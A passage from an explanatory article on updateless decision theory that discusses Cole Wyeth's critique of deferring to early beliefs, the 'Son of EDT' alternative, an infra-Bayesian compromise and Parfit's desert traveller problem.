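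The result for UDT1.1 carries over to a credal set, because if a policy's value under every distribution in the set depends only on outward behaviour, then so does its lowest value. The result for UDT1.0 does not carry over so easily, as the example of the two locks shows. An agent that expects to leave the back door open in the evening would choose in the morning to modify itself to lock both doors. The fourth assumption fails here, even though no predictor is involved and a Bayesian agent would not have this problem. Any worst-case theorem would also have to specify how the agent conditions a set of distributions on its own choices.

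### Waiting to commit

Cole Wyeth doubts that an agent should defer to its earliest beliefs at all. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), he argues that updatelessness takes the Bayesian ideal of consistency too far. Bayesians with reasonable priors can usually hope that evidence will correct their mistakes. An updateless agent loses much of this protection, and it loses more the earlier the beliefs it defers to. The strongest form of updatelessness requires an agent to honour every commitment it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. If the agent also defers to its early beliefs about mathematics, a mistake in those beliefs could make it follow a bad strategy for ever.

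Wyeth prefers an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows, including any mathematics it has worked out, to decide which commitments to make. Each commitment is fixed once made. Decision theorists on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of EDT". It should do well against predictors it anticipated. In the original counterfactual mugging, where it learns the rules and the result of the coin flip together, it will refuse to pay unless it has already made a commitment that covers the case.

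Wyeth admits that this agent could share the faults of an updateless one. If it can modify itself as soon as it exists, it may lock in bad commitments while it knows almost nothing. It may also make a long series of strange modifications, and nobody has a neat theory of where they would lead.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested another compromise, this one involving infra-Bayesianism. The agent would act on its prior about the physical world but learn about logic in the ordinary way, without deferring to its early mathematical beliefs. It would keep paying a predictor that had tossed a coin, but would eventually stop paying one that had used a digit of π. The commenter proposed expressing this as a regret condition in Formal Computational Realism, the later name for infra-Bayesian physicalism. They believed the condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but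 had not yet proved it.

Wyeth also wonders whether a prior could make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart enough to judge them. A wide credal set has a similar effect, as in the mugging on a digit of π, but it helps only if the agent treats its early refusal as provisional.

Delaying a commitment can also be more dangerous than making it. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue only someone who is going to pay $10,000 on reaching town. If the traveller thinks the driver might leave whatever happens, the worst case is death with or without a commitment to pay, so worst-case choice gives no reason to commit. If the traveller is sure of at least a 1 per cent chance that the driver responds to such commitments, committing is better, because the traveller pays only after being rescued. But the traveller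 has to learn about that chance before the driver decides.
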